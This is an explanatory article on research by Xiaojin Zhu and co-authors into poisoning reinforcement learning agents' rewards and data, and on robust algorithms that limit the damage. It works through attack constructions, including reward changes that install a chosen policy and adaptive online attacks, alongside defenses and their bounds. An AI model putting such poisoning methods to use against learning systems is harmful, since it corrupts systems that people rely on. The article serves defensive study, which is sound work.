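# Xiaojin Zhu's work on defending reinforcement learning against corrupted data

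## What can an attacker do by corrupting a reinforcement learner's data?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. Anyone who can alter the rewards or other records it learns from can therefore alter its behavior. Xiaojin Zhu, who also publishes as Jerry Zhu, has studied both how to attack such learners and how to defend them. Zhu is a Vilas Distinguished Achievement Professor of computer sciences at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studies optimal teaching, sequential decision making and learning in games. Optimal teaching is the study of which data will lead a learner to a chosen result, and an attacker who picks harmful data is solving much the same problem. On its University of Wisconsin-Madison research page, *Adversarial Machine Learning, Security, and Trustworthy AI*, Zhu's group lists attacks from 2015 onward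 on topic models, forecasting models and other learners, and a smaller number of defenses.

The main defensive results for reinforcement learning came in two papers by Xuezhou Zhang, Yiding Chen, Zhu and Wen Sun. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) covers agents that gather their own experience. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2022, covers agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Zhang, the first author, and Chen were then at Wisconsin, and Sun was at Cornell University.

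### Reinforcement learning in outline

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

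The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, not just at the next step. Levine, Kumar and colleagues explain in their 2020 tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that the usual objective weights later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

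The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. The Q function, Q(s, a), is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The optimal Q function, Q\*, satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets Q\*(s, a) equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. An agent that knows Q\* can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q\* in each state. The difference in Q\* between the best and second-best actions is called the action gap, and it largely determines how hard an environment is to attack.

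Q-learning is a classic way to find Q\*. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, usually takes the action with the highest entry, and occasionally tries a random one. After each step, it moves the entry for that state and action part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to Q\* if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often (recounted in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, 2026).

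Q-learning in this form is online, meaning that the agent's current policy determines what data it sees next. In offline or batch learning, someone else has already collected the data, and the agent cannot run experiments. Each entry in the dataset is a tuple of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Offline learning suits fields such as medicine and driving, where records of competent humans are plentiful and letting a half-trained agent experiment could kill people. An offline attacker can study the whole dataset before changing it, whereas an online attacker has to act as the data arrives but can also steer where the agent goes next.

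### Poisoning a fixed dataset

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) examined the offline case in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. Their attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy and may change only the rewards in the dataset. The attacker knows how the victim learns. The victim, a simple learner for tabular environments, estimates transition probabilities by counting and rewards by averaging, then computes the best policy for the estimated environment.

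The main result is that an attacker can make any target policy the learner's unique best policy by altering the rewards. This requires only that every state-action pair occur at least once in the data, which the learner needs anyway. The proof relies on a one-to-one correspondence between reward tables and optimal Q tables, so the attacker can choose a Q table and solve for the rewards that produce it. The proof uses a table that gives the target action some value m in every state and gives every other action 0. The rewards are then (1 − γ)m for target actions and −γm for the rest. With γ = 0.9 and m = 1, these are 0.1 and −0.9, so the altered rewards need not be extreme.

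What varies is the price. Suppose that the attacker measures cost by the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares of the reward changes) and wants the target action to win by a margin m in every state. Let G be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best competing action beats the target action on clean data, plus m. Let T be the number of tuples and n the number of times the rarest state-action pair appears. Ma and colleagues proved that the cheapest attack satisfies

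½(1 − γ) · G · √n ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · G · √T.

Both bounds are proportional to G, which the attacker can compute from the clean data before starting. At γ = 0.9, the upper bound is at least 19 times the lower one, so the bounds give only a rough estimate of how much the attacker must change the data.

The paper's smallest example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The dataset has four tuples, one for each state and action. On clean data, staying has a Q value of 10 (a reward of 1 forever) and moving has a Q value of 9 (no reward now, then 0.9 × 10), so the learner stays. The attacker wants the learner to move in both states, with the Q value of moving at least 1 higher than that of staying.

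The smallest attack, measured by Euclidean norm, changes each of the four rewards by 1, so that the reward is 0 for staying and 1 for moving. The Q values swap, and the learner moves. Adding the margin requirements for the two states cancels the future values and leaves the condition that the two rewards for moving must together exceed the two rewards for staying by at least 2. On clean data they fall short by 2, so the changes must total at least 4. The norm is smallest when the attacker spreads that total evenly, which gives √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Here G = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, n = 1 and T = 4, so the theorem's bounds are 0.1 and 3.8.

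Making small changes to many records is the best plan only under this measure of an attack's size. Raising just the reward for moving out of A from 0 to 5 would also make moving the best action in both states, because an agent that kept moving would collect 5 on every second step. That attack has a size of 5 instead of 2 but changes only one record in four. Ma and colleagues observe that an attacker who minimizes the sum of absolute changes can succeed by altering only a small fraction of the data, and that such sparse attacks can be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

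Their larger experiments suggest that small changes to the rewards are often enough. In two grid mazes, the attacker diverted the agent onto a chosen path with changes of about 2.64 and 0.38, where the clean rewards had norms of 21.61 and 11.09. In a simulated vehicle with 400 records, a change of 0.73 against a norm of 112.94 made the learned controller steer close to the attacker's destination. The vehicle's controller was a linear quadratic regulator, a standard method for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so the attacker could induce only policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost.

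### Poisoning an agent as it learns

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an online attacker who sits between the environment and a Q-learning agent. At every step, the attacker sees the agent's current Q table and can change the reward by up to Δ in either direction. The paper examines how large Δ must be for the attack to succeed.

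If it is small enough, the agent is safe. An attacker who adds Δ to every reward raises each Q value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, or Δ/(1 − γ), and no other strategy within the limit can push the values further in the long run. To make a worse action look better than the best one, the attacker can at most lower the one and raise the other by that amount. Hence Q-learning still ends up with the optimal policy whenever

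Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest action gap) / 2.

For γ = 0.9 and an action gap of 1, the safe threshold is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05.

Conversely, if Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap that the attacker must overturn to install the target policy, an attack exists that forces the agent to follow that policy in all but a finite number of steps. With the same numbers, this upper threshold is 0.95. The theorems don't determine whether an attack can succeed when Δ is between 0.05 and 0.95, but simulations show that attacks can succeed between the two thresholds. On a five-state chain with calculated thresholds of 0.0069 and 0.132, attacks worked at a limit of 0.1, so the researchers concluded that their thresholds are not tight.

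Zhang and colleagues conclude from the lower threshold that designers can make an agent harder to poison by choosing rewards that separate good actions from bad ones by wide margins. This helps only if the attacker's limit does not grow with the rewards. For example, multiplying every reward by ten widens every gap tenfold, but if the rewards come from clicks, an attacker who can fake a click can presumably also change the reward by ten times as much.

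The second finding compares how long two kinds of attack take. A non-adaptive attack decides each change using only the current state, action and next state. An adaptive attack also uses the agent's Q table, so it can lure the agent towards the states that matter and fix its behavior there one state at a time. The paper proves a bound on the time needed that is polynomial in the number of states for the adaptive attack, but gives an exponential bound for the non-adaptive one, because the attacker has to wait for random exploration to take the agent everywhere.

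The polynomial bound applies only when the attacker cares about a few states (at most on the order of the logarithm of their number), the environment is easy to cross, as a grid is, and Δ is large enough never to get in the way. The exponential bound is an upper bound, so a faster non-adaptive attack may exist. Experiments showed a similar gap, though. On chains of 3 to 12 states with a generous limit of Δ = 2, the time needed by the best non-adaptive attack that the researchers could find grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the time needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly. On the five-state chain with Δ = 1, the best adaptive attack took about 13 steps to gain permanent control.

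The structure of an environment can make reward poisoning fail, even against ordinary learners with no defenses. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which Xuezhou Zhang co-wrote, studies linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Because state-action pairs share features, an attacker who makes one action look worse may unavoidably change how others look. The paper gives an optimization problem whose solution determines whether an attacker can install a given policy with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In some environments, no such attack exists. Table-like environments are a special case, for which the analysis recovers the upper threshold from 2020.

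### From limits on size to limits on number

The 2020 safety result depends on a cap on the size of each change. A defender can sometimes enforce a cap, for instance by rejecting rewards outside a legal range, but that range may still allow large changes. In *The Game Changer Problem*, a paper on steering players by changing a game's payoffs, Han, Wu and colleagues, including Zhu (2026), point out that an attack using only legitimate payoff values can be hard to detect.

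An alternative is to limit how many records the attacker controls but allow any change to those records. This is called ε-contamination, where ε is the corrupted fraction. It comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data is bad. In the classic version, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, a share 1 − ε of the sample comes from the distribution of interest and a share ε comes from an arbitrary one (Kamath, 2024, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*). Huber's adversary can only add bad points and must do so without seeing the good ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) adopts a stronger version, in which the adversary can inspect the whole sample and then replace up to a fraction ε of it with anything.

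Naive methods can fail even when ε is tiny. If one of 100 measurements close to 10 is replaced with 1,000,000, the average jumps to about 10,000, while the median hardly moves. But no method avoids error entirely because, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain, an adversary can take two populations with slightly different means and corrupt samples from each so that the samples look identical. Some error then remains however much data the statistician collects, and the realistic goal is to keep it small when ε is small.

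Zhu and co-authors adapted the strong version to reinforcement learning in two ways. In their 2021 paper on online learning, the adversary knows the environment and the algorithm, watches each step as it happens, and can replace the reward and next state with anything in up to a fraction ε of episodes. The paper's algorithm, Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG), is designed for this setting. In their 2022 paper on offline learning, the adversary reads the complete dataset and then replaces up to a fraction ε of its tuples with arbitrary ones before the robust algorithm, R-LSVI, receives the data.

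One reason to assume such a powerful opponent is that it matches how some systems are attacked in practice. In 2016 a group of Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist and misogynistic remarks. A hostile user of such a chatbot is one among many, but in their own conversations they control both the feedback it receives and what happens next. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model in which the attacker can change only rewards leaves out the second kind of control. They also note that earlier methods for handling corrupted transitions tolerated only a share of bad data that shrank towards zero as learning went on, whereas a constant share of hostile users produces a constant share of bad episodes.

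The other reason is that a worst-case guarantee does not require the defender to guess what went wrong. It holds for a faulty sensor, a data-entry error or a deliberate attack, as long as at most a fraction ε of the data is corrupted. It does not cover some attackers, such as one who changes every reward slightly, as in the smallest attack on the four tuples.

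## Can an agent that learns by trial and error tolerate a fixed share of corrupted episodes?

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) presents one of the earlier methods whose guarantees require the share of corrupted episodes to shrink as training gets longer. The agent does not know the number of corrupted episodes, C. It runs several learners side by side, each prepared for a different amount of corruption, and uses the more cautious ones to correct the faster ones. The paper measures success by regret, the total reward the agent loses during training compared with always following the best policy. In table-like environments, its bound on regret grows at least as fast as C√T, where T is the length of training.

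Suppose training lasts a million episodes, each worth at most 1, and an adversary corrupts 1% of them. Counting T in episodes for simplicity, C is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so the bound is at least 10 million. The agent can lose at most 1 million, so the bound guarantees nothing. The algorithm might still do well, but no theorem shows that it does.

In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang and colleagues gave the first meaningful guarantee for a constant share of corrupted episodes. Their guarantee also holds against a stronger adversary than the one Lykouris and colleagues studied. Lykouris and colleagues' adversary must fix an episode's rewards and transition probabilities before the episode starts, so the agent can protect itself by acting randomly. Under ε-contamination, the adversary can see each action and its outcome before deciding what to corrupt.

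### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Some damage is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, the learned policy falls short of the best one by ε/(2(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that shortfall is 0.05, compared with a largest possible value of 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The proof uses two environments that differ only in the effect of action A. The agent chooses once between actions A and B, then enters either a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever or a state that gives no reward. Action B leads to each state with probability 1/2. Action A leads to the rewarding state with probability (1 − ε)/2 in the first environment and (1 + ε)/2 in the second. B is better in the first environment and A is better in the second. The wrong choice lowers the expected return by ε/2 times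 the value of the rewarding state, which is about 1/(1 − γ).

In the first environment, when the agent chooses A and lands in the worthless state, the adversary sometimes reports the rewarding state instead. It must do this in a share ε of the episodes, on average, to make A look exactly as it does in the second environment. The number of changes it needs depends on chance, but it stays within budget at least half the time. The agent then sees the same data in both environments, and whichever action it prefers is wrong in one of them. Collecting more episodes does not help, because the adversary's budget grows with them.

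### Why natural policy gradient withstands bounded rewards

Natural policy gradient (NPG) is an older method that was not designed to resist attacks. It repeatedly estimates how good each action is and shifts the policy towards the better ones. In the version Zhang and colleagues analyze, d features describe each state-action pair, and the policy has a vector of weights, θ, with one weight per feature. The policy chooses an action with probability proportional to e raised to the weighted sum of its features.

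In each iteration, the agent runs M episodes with its current policy. In each episode it records one state-action pair and then adds up the rewards that follow, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ. A reward t steps away therefore enters the sum with probability γᵗ, so the sum equals the pair's Q value on average. The agent then fits a linear regression that predicts these sums from the features, and adds the regression weights, multiplied by a small learning rate η, to θ.

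This last step multiplies the probability of each action by e^(η × estimated Q value) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if two actions have estimated values of 10 and 9 and η is 0.1, each iteration multiplies the odds in favor of the better action by e^0.1, or about 1.1. If the odds start even, they reach about 148 to 1 after 50 iterations.

The adversary can influence the policy only through the regression. In a corrupted episode, it can make the agent record any state-action pair and a false sum of rewards. But if the false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, their sum cannot exceed the length of the episode, and very long episodes are rare because the agent decides at random when to stop. This limits how much each episode can affect the regression. If the adversary controls a share ε of the episodes, their combined effect is proportional to ε, and the mean squared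 error of the predicted Q values is at most proportional to ε as well. Sampling error adds to this, but it vanishes as M grows.

The second half of the proof turns this error into a loss of reward. It uses a lemma from earlier work on NPG, which bounds the average optimality gap over T iterations:

average gap ≤ (W/(1 − γ)) · √(2 log|A| / T) + average of √(4|A|κ · error / (1 − γ)³)

Here |A| is the number of actions, W is a cap on the length of the regression's weight vector, and "error" is the mean squared error in one iteration. The first term comes from changing the policy gradually, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of iterations grows. The second term contains a square root because the loss depends on the size of the errors rather than their squares, so a squared error proportional to ε becomes an optimality gap proportional to √ε. The adversary gains nothing by concentrating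 its budget on a few iterations, because quadrupling the corruption in one iteration only doubles that iteration's bound.

The relative condition number κ measures how well the training data cover the states that the best policy visits. NPG does not explore, so Zhang and colleagues assume that training episodes can start from a reset distribution, a spread of starting states and actions that covers the important ones. In a table-like environment, if the data include some important state-action pair only a tenth as often as they should, κ is at least 10. The theorem also assumes that every policy's Q function is linear in the features, which is true in table-like environments and linear MDPs.

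For table-like environments, the corruption part of the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

√(|A|κε / (1 − γ)⁵).

This bound does not grow with the number of states, but it depends heavily on the discount factor. With two actions, perfect coverage (κ = 1), γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it equals √(0.02/0.00001), or about 45. A policy's value can be at most 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The bound drops below 10 only when ε is below 0.0005, or one episode in 2,000, and the omitted constants make the real requirement stricter. The theorem does establish how the loss shrinks as corruption becomes rare.

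### Filtering out unbounded rewards

If the adversary can report rewards of any size, a single episode with a reward of minus one billion can ruin the regression. Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) replaces NPG's regression method with SEVER, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues introduced in *Sever* (2018).

The simple method of dropping the points that the fitted model predicts worst can fail to remove outliers, because a coordinated group of them may pull the model so far that the false points fit better than the real ones. SEVER instead uses each point's gradient, which is the direction and strength with which that point pulls on the fitted weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues reason that outliers can do serious damage only if their gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. Such outliers make the gradients vary unusually widely along that direction.

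SEVER fits an ordinary regression, computes each point's gradient and subtracts the average gradient. It then finds the direction along which the gradients vary most (the top singular vector) and scores each point by its squared distance from the average along that direction. If the average score is below a threshold, it stops. Otherwise it draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, deletes every point above the cutoff and starts again with the rest.

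The random cutoff makes a point's chance of deletion proportional to its score. As long as the average score is above the threshold, corrupted points account for at least half of the total score, so each round removes, on average, at least as many corrupted points as clean ones. In a spam classification test with 1% corrupted data, SEVER had an error rate of about 7%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other methods and 3% on clean data.

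The original theorem guarantees success with probability 9/10, which is awkward for a method that runs a new regression in every iteration. Zhang and colleagues therefore reworked the proof to bound the expected error. Their bound on FPG's optimality gap is, again up to constants and logarithms,

√(|A|κ(W² + σW) / (1 − γ)⁴) · ε^(1/4),

where σ² is a limit on the variance of the clean rewards.

The rate is worse than √ε because some outliers can shift the average while adding no more variance than the clean data already has. Suppose the clean gradients have a variance of 1 along some direction, and the adversary places 1% of the points (ε = 0.01) at a distance of 10. This adds only about 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance, which a filter may have to accept, but it moves the average by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is √ε. The regression's squared error is then of order √ε instead of ε, and the square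 root in the regret lemma turns this into ε^(1/4). At this rate, halving the bound requires reducing the corruption to one sixteenth.

Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantees as independent of dimension because d does not appear in the bounds. However, the FPG bound contains W, which in a table-like environment generally grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. A separate argument removes this dependence for NPG with bounded rewards, but the paper has no matching result for FPG.

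In theory, neither method needs to know ε, because the number of iterations, the number of episodes in each and the learning rate depend only on how accurate the policy should be. An adversary may overwhelm the filter in some iterations by using much of its budget there, but it can do this in only a limited number of iterations, and the cap W limits the harm in each.

### Exploring without a good starting distribution

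The need for a reset distribution is a serious restriction, because where a good policy goes is part of what the agent has to learn. Zhang and colleagues also analyze a version that explores on its own, based on Policy Cover-Policy Gradient. This method stores past policies and gives the agent a bonus for trying state-action pairs unlike those that these policies visited. The bound on the version's optimality gap is of order d²ε^(1/7). The algorithm must be given ε, and the proof covers only bounded false rewards.

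The formula does not support the paper's remark that the bound becomes empty once d reaches the order of ε^(−2/3), about 22 for ε = 0.01. If the largest possible value is 1, d²ε^(1/7) reaches it when d = ε^(−1/14), about 1.4 for the same ε. If the largest possible value is 10, the bound at that ε is empty from d = 5 upward. A table with five states and two actions already has d = 10, and there the formula falls below 10 only when ε is below one in 10 million. These figures leave out the constants, which would weaken the bound further. The result does show that the loss goes to zero with ε for an agent that explores, but it has little practical use as a guarantee.

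### Tests on simulated robots

The experimental results are much more favorable than the bounds. Zhang and colleagues tested FPG on six tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent learns to move robot bodies. The theorems do not apply to these tests because the tasks have continuous actions and the policies are neural networks. The researchers started from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a widely used relative of NPG, and added a SEVER-like filter to the step that corresponds to the regression.

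The attacker controlled 1% of the episodes. In those, it flipped the sign of every reward and multiplied it by a factor δ. The researchers tried δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, using three random seeds per experiment, and reported results for the value that did the most damage to each learner. Ordinary TRPO learned well on clean data but failed completely under attack on all six tasks, and δ = 64 was the most damaging value each time. With or without the attack, FPG did about as well as TRPO did on clean data.

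On Humanoid, the hardest task, ordinary TRPO also withstood the attack when δ was 4 or less, which fits the theorem about bounded rewards. FPG withstood the attack at every value of δ tested. Its filter caught a larger share of the corrupted data as δ grew, so the filter was least accurate when the attack did the least harm.

In a separate demonstration with δ = 100, the simulated Half-Cheetah learned to run backward when trained with TRPO and forward when trained with FPG. The attack's effect on average reward helps explain the reversal. For the same behavior, the average reward under attack is 0.99 − 0.01δ times the true one. This factor is 0.95 at δ = 4, 0.35 at δ = 64, and slightly negative at δ = 100, so at δ = 100 the agent earns more reward on average by doing the opposite of what its designers want.

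The version of FPG in these tests required an upper bound on ε and always discarded twice that share of the data, or 2% here, even when there was no attack. The comparison also omits a simpler alternative, which is to clip rewards to their legal range when the designer knows it. TRPO's success at δ ≤ 4 suggests that clipping alone would have stopped much of this attack. FPG has a clearer advantage where the range is unknown.

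Filtering also takes a lot of computation for large networks, because it uses a matrix with a column for every parameter. Zhang and colleagues list two open problems: designing a filter that needs less computation, and finding out whether the same approach would protect other popular methods such as PPO and SAC.

### Later work on the open questions

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether an agent can explore for itself and still have a guarantee that does not depend on dimension. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) made progress on exploration in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm for tabular environments has regret of order √T + C without needing C as an input. In the example with a million episodes, that is 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000, or about 0.01 per episode. But the guarantee assumes that the adversary commits before each episode and keeps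 its rewards within the legal range. The full bound also multiplies C by the number of state-action pairs, so with 100 pairs and 1% corruption it again guarantees nothing.

Results on linear bandits, which are one-step problems with rewards linear in d features, suggest that an agent that starts from scratch cannot avoid such a factor. An adversary with corruption budget C who acts after seeing the agent's choice can force a regret of order dC. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, present an algorithm that matches this limit up to logarithmic factors, even when the true rewards change adversarially over time. The factor d arises because an agent that explores d unrelated actions evenly tries each one in only 1/d of the rounds. An adversary who can corrupt a share ε of all rounds, and corrupts only rounds with one chosen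 action, therefore controls a share dε of the evidence about that action.

The paper also left open the best possible rate, since its lower bound is of order ε and FPG's guarantee is of order ε^(1/4). The closest later result is for Q-learning. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) consider an adversary who can replace the reward with any value, but only at steps selected at random with probability ε. Their algorithm stores all past rewards for each state-action pair and averages them after trimming the extremes. It ignores any average outside a plausible range. The error in its Q function includes a term of order √ε that more data cannot remove, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. The algorithm needs to know ε or an upper bound on it, which FPG in theory does not.

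These matching bounds apply to errors in the Q function, not to the optimality gap. An agent whose Q values are all off by less than half the action gap still chooses the best action in every state, so its optimality gap is zero. But when clean rewards can be very large, the same rate can apply to the agent's choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 once in 100 tries and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.1, while another always gives 0.05. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can often erase all the rewards from the first action, and the agent then cannot tell it from an action that never gives a reward. Whichever action the agent chooses, it loses an average of 0.05 in one of the two cases. If ε is 100 times smaller, the large reward can be 100 times rarer and ten times larger with the same variance, so the loss shrinks only tenfold, in line with √ε. For the unbounded rewards that FPG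 handles, the best possible rate therefore lies between √ε and ε^(1/4).

Noise in the clean rewards lets the adversary hide corrupted ones. Maity and Mitra point out that if clean rewards have no noise and ε is below 1/2, the median of the rewards for each state-action pair is eventually exact, and the √ε term disappears. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) also obtained an error proportional to √ε in a setting where the environment reacts to the agent's policy. Their error measures how far the agent's final policy is from one that remains stable under retraining.

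Maity and Mitra's first algorithm has a weakness that their lower bound does not account for: its corruption term is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits the rarest state-action pair. With 100 equally common pairs, this factor makes the term 100 times larger. Their July 2026 follow-up, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, removes the factor for corrupted rewards by collecting data in large batches and updating the Q table only once per batch. The new algorithm also tolerates false reports of the next state. Because the values of next states have a known range, the algorithm can clip them, which makes the error in their estimated average proportional to ε instead of √ε.

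## Can a good policy be learned from a fixed dataset that is partly corrupted?

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot go back and try a suspicious action again. In their AISTATS 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues show that this rules out some kinds of protection that an online learner can have. The adversary may replace any share ε of the tuples. The paper uses episodes of H steps instead of a discount factor. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so a policy's value is at most H.

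### The least-sampled action is the weak point

No algorithm can guarantee an optimality gap smaller than the order of Hdε, where d is the feature dimension. (The abstract of the first preprint gives dε, but the theorem includes the factor H in both versions.) In a tabular environment, d is the number of state-action pairs, and the adversary does the most damage by using all its allowed corruptions on the pair with the fewest records.

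Suppose a dataset has 10,000 tuples covering 50 pairs. At least one pair, X, then has no more than 200 tuples. With ε = 0.01 the adversary can change 100 tuples, which is at least half of X's. If X never gives a reward, the adversary can make its average reward look like 0.5. Suppose another pair, Y, gives 0.25 on average. The data look the same whether X really gives 0.5 or nothing. A learner that chooses X loses 0.25 per step if X gives nothing, and one that chooses Y loses the same amount if X really gives 0.5. Over an episode of 10 steps in which the agent can keep repeating its choice, the loss is 2.5 out of a possible 10.

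This is the paper's informal argument. The formal proof uses a tree of states that the agent must cross before reaching the rewards, and its constant is smaller. With 5 states and 10 actions, again 50 state-action pairs, the formal proof gives a loss of 1 out of 10 with probability at least 1/4.

The bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and never looks at the records. It also holds if the learner chose how to spread the data over the pairs, as long as it did not know the environment. As in online learning, more data does not help. Once d reaches 1/ε, or 100 in this example, the adversary can rewrite every record of the least-sampled pair.

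Robust statistics has no such penalty for dimension. When a statistician estimates the mean of a distribution with many coordinates, each record carries information about all of them, and the error of good methods does not grow with the number of coordinates. In a table-like environment, each record describes only one state-action pair, so the adversary can concentrate on a single pair, much as it can on a single action in a linear bandit.

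### Learning backward from the last step

R-LSVI, the paper's algorithm, is a robust version of least-squares value iteration. It randomly splits the dataset into H parts, one for each step of the episode, and then works backward from the last step.

At step H there are no later rewards to consider, so the algorithm fits a regression that predicts the immediate reward from the features of the state and action. In each state, the policy for that step takes the action with the highest predicted value, and that prediction becomes the state's estimated value. At step H − 1, the algorithm predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state and picks the best action the same way. It repeats this back to step 1. Before choosing actions, it can subtract a penalty from each prediction, and it always clips the result to the range possible in the remaining steps.

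Clipping limits the harm from a false next state, but a false reward can be arbitrarily large. The algorithm therefore needs a regression method that tolerates arbitrary corruption in a share ε of the records. Zhang and colleagues allow any method with two properties. If the data cover every direction in feature space, the error in the regression weights must be proportional to ε, plus sampling error. If they do not, the mean squared error of the predictions on clean data must still be proportional to ε. Existing methods from robust statistics have these properties, and ordinary least squares is enough when all rewards, including the false ones, lie between 0 and 1.

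The random split is needed only for the proof, so an implementation can leave it out. It makes the value estimates for step h + 1 independent of the data used at step h, which removes a factor of √d compared with the usual argument but adds a factor of H.

### What full coverage buys

Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. In a table-like environment, this is the share of the data that the rarest state-action pair makes up. If ξ is above zero, R-LSVI needs no penalty. With an unlimited amount of data, its optimality gap is at most of order

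(σ + H) · H² · ε / ξ,

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The proof multiplies the largest error at any step by 2H, because errors add up along an episode.

ξ can be at most 1/d, so the best case is of order H³dε when the noise is no larger than H. This matches the lower bound in d and ε but exceeds it by a factor of H². For d = 50, H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 500, although no policy can lose more than 10. It falls below 10 only when ε is under 1 in 5,000, before counting constants.

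The algorithm does not need ε or ξ as inputs, provided that the regression method does not either. However, full coverage is a strong requirement, because records of competent doctors or drivers contain few examples of bad decisions.

### Subtracting a penalty where data is thin

For partial coverage, the paper compares the learned policy with any policy that the data cover reasonably well, not only the optimal policy. The relative condition number κ again measures coverage. In the tabular setting, if the comparison policy visits a state-action pair that never appears in the data, κ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee relative to that policy.

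An action with few records can look excellent by luck or because of the adversary. R-LSVI therefore subtracts an amount that grows as the data become thinner, which the literature calls a pessimism bonus. Leaving out constants and sampling error, Zhang and colleagues describe their bonus as

H√ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where φ is the feature vector of the state-action pair and Λ is the covariance matrix of the features in the corrupted data, with a small multiple of the identity added. In a table-like environment this is H√(ε/ν), where ν is the pair's share of the data. With H = 10 and ε = 0.01, a pair with a quarter of the data loses 2 and a pair with 1% loses 10, the whole of its possible value. At 1% the adversary could have forged every record of that pair, so the penalty is reasonable.

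The proof first shows that, with high probability, the bonus is at least as large as the error in each prediction, so the algorithm does not overestimate any action. The optimality gap is then at most twice the total bonus over the states and actions the comparison policy would visit. Errors about actions this policy never takes do not affect the bound, so the data need to cover only one good policy. When reward noise is moderate, the resulting corruption term is of order H²d√(κε). As in the online analysis, the square root appears because the regression guarantee bounds a squared error.

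At realistic sizes, this guarantee is even weaker than the one for full coverage. With d = 50, H = 10, ε = 0.01 and perfect coverage (κ = 1), the term is again 500, but it falls below 10 only when ε is under 1 in 250,000. The bonus in the theorem also contains a factor of about 2√d that the simplified formula omits. With these numbers, the bonus is more than 10 for every action unless a constant the paper doesn't specify is small. Clipping would then set every value to zero, so the algorithm could not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

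Lykouris and colleagues had used the bonus Hε · √(φᵀΛ⁻²φ) for online learning. In the tabular case, it equals Hε/ν, where ν is a state-action pair's share of the data. This is smaller than the new bonus for every pair whose share exceeds ε. For the pair with a quarter of the data, it is 0.4 instead of 2. The new bonus is useful when pairs share features and the data hardly vary in some direction of the feature space.

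Zhang and colleagues show this in a simulation with three features, a million records, ε = 0.01 and H = 1. They reduced the variance of the data in one direction and compared both bonuses with the largest error an adversary could cause by changing rewards and next states within their legal range. With good coverage, the older bonus was only slightly above that error, and the new one was further above it. As the variance shrank, the older bonus grew rapidly, while the new one and the error stayed bounded. Averaged over the data, the new bonus is at most roughly H√(dε), or 0.17 here, however poor the coverage is in one direction.

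The new bonus also helps in online learning. According to the paper, it could let the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues tolerate corruption in a share T^(−1/2) of episodes in linear MDPs, instead of T^(−3/4). If T is a million episodes, that is about 1,000 corrupted episodes instead of 32.

Neither bonus is tight, and Zhang and colleagues suggest in the preprint that replacing √ε with ε may require a better one. They also ask whether the factor d can be avoided in easier tasks, such as estimating the value of a given policy or imitating an expert.

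### Why the algorithm must be told how much to distrust

The bonus contains ε, so the algorithm must be given ε or an upper bound on it. The paper's last theorem shows that no algorithm can avoid this requirement when coverage is partial.

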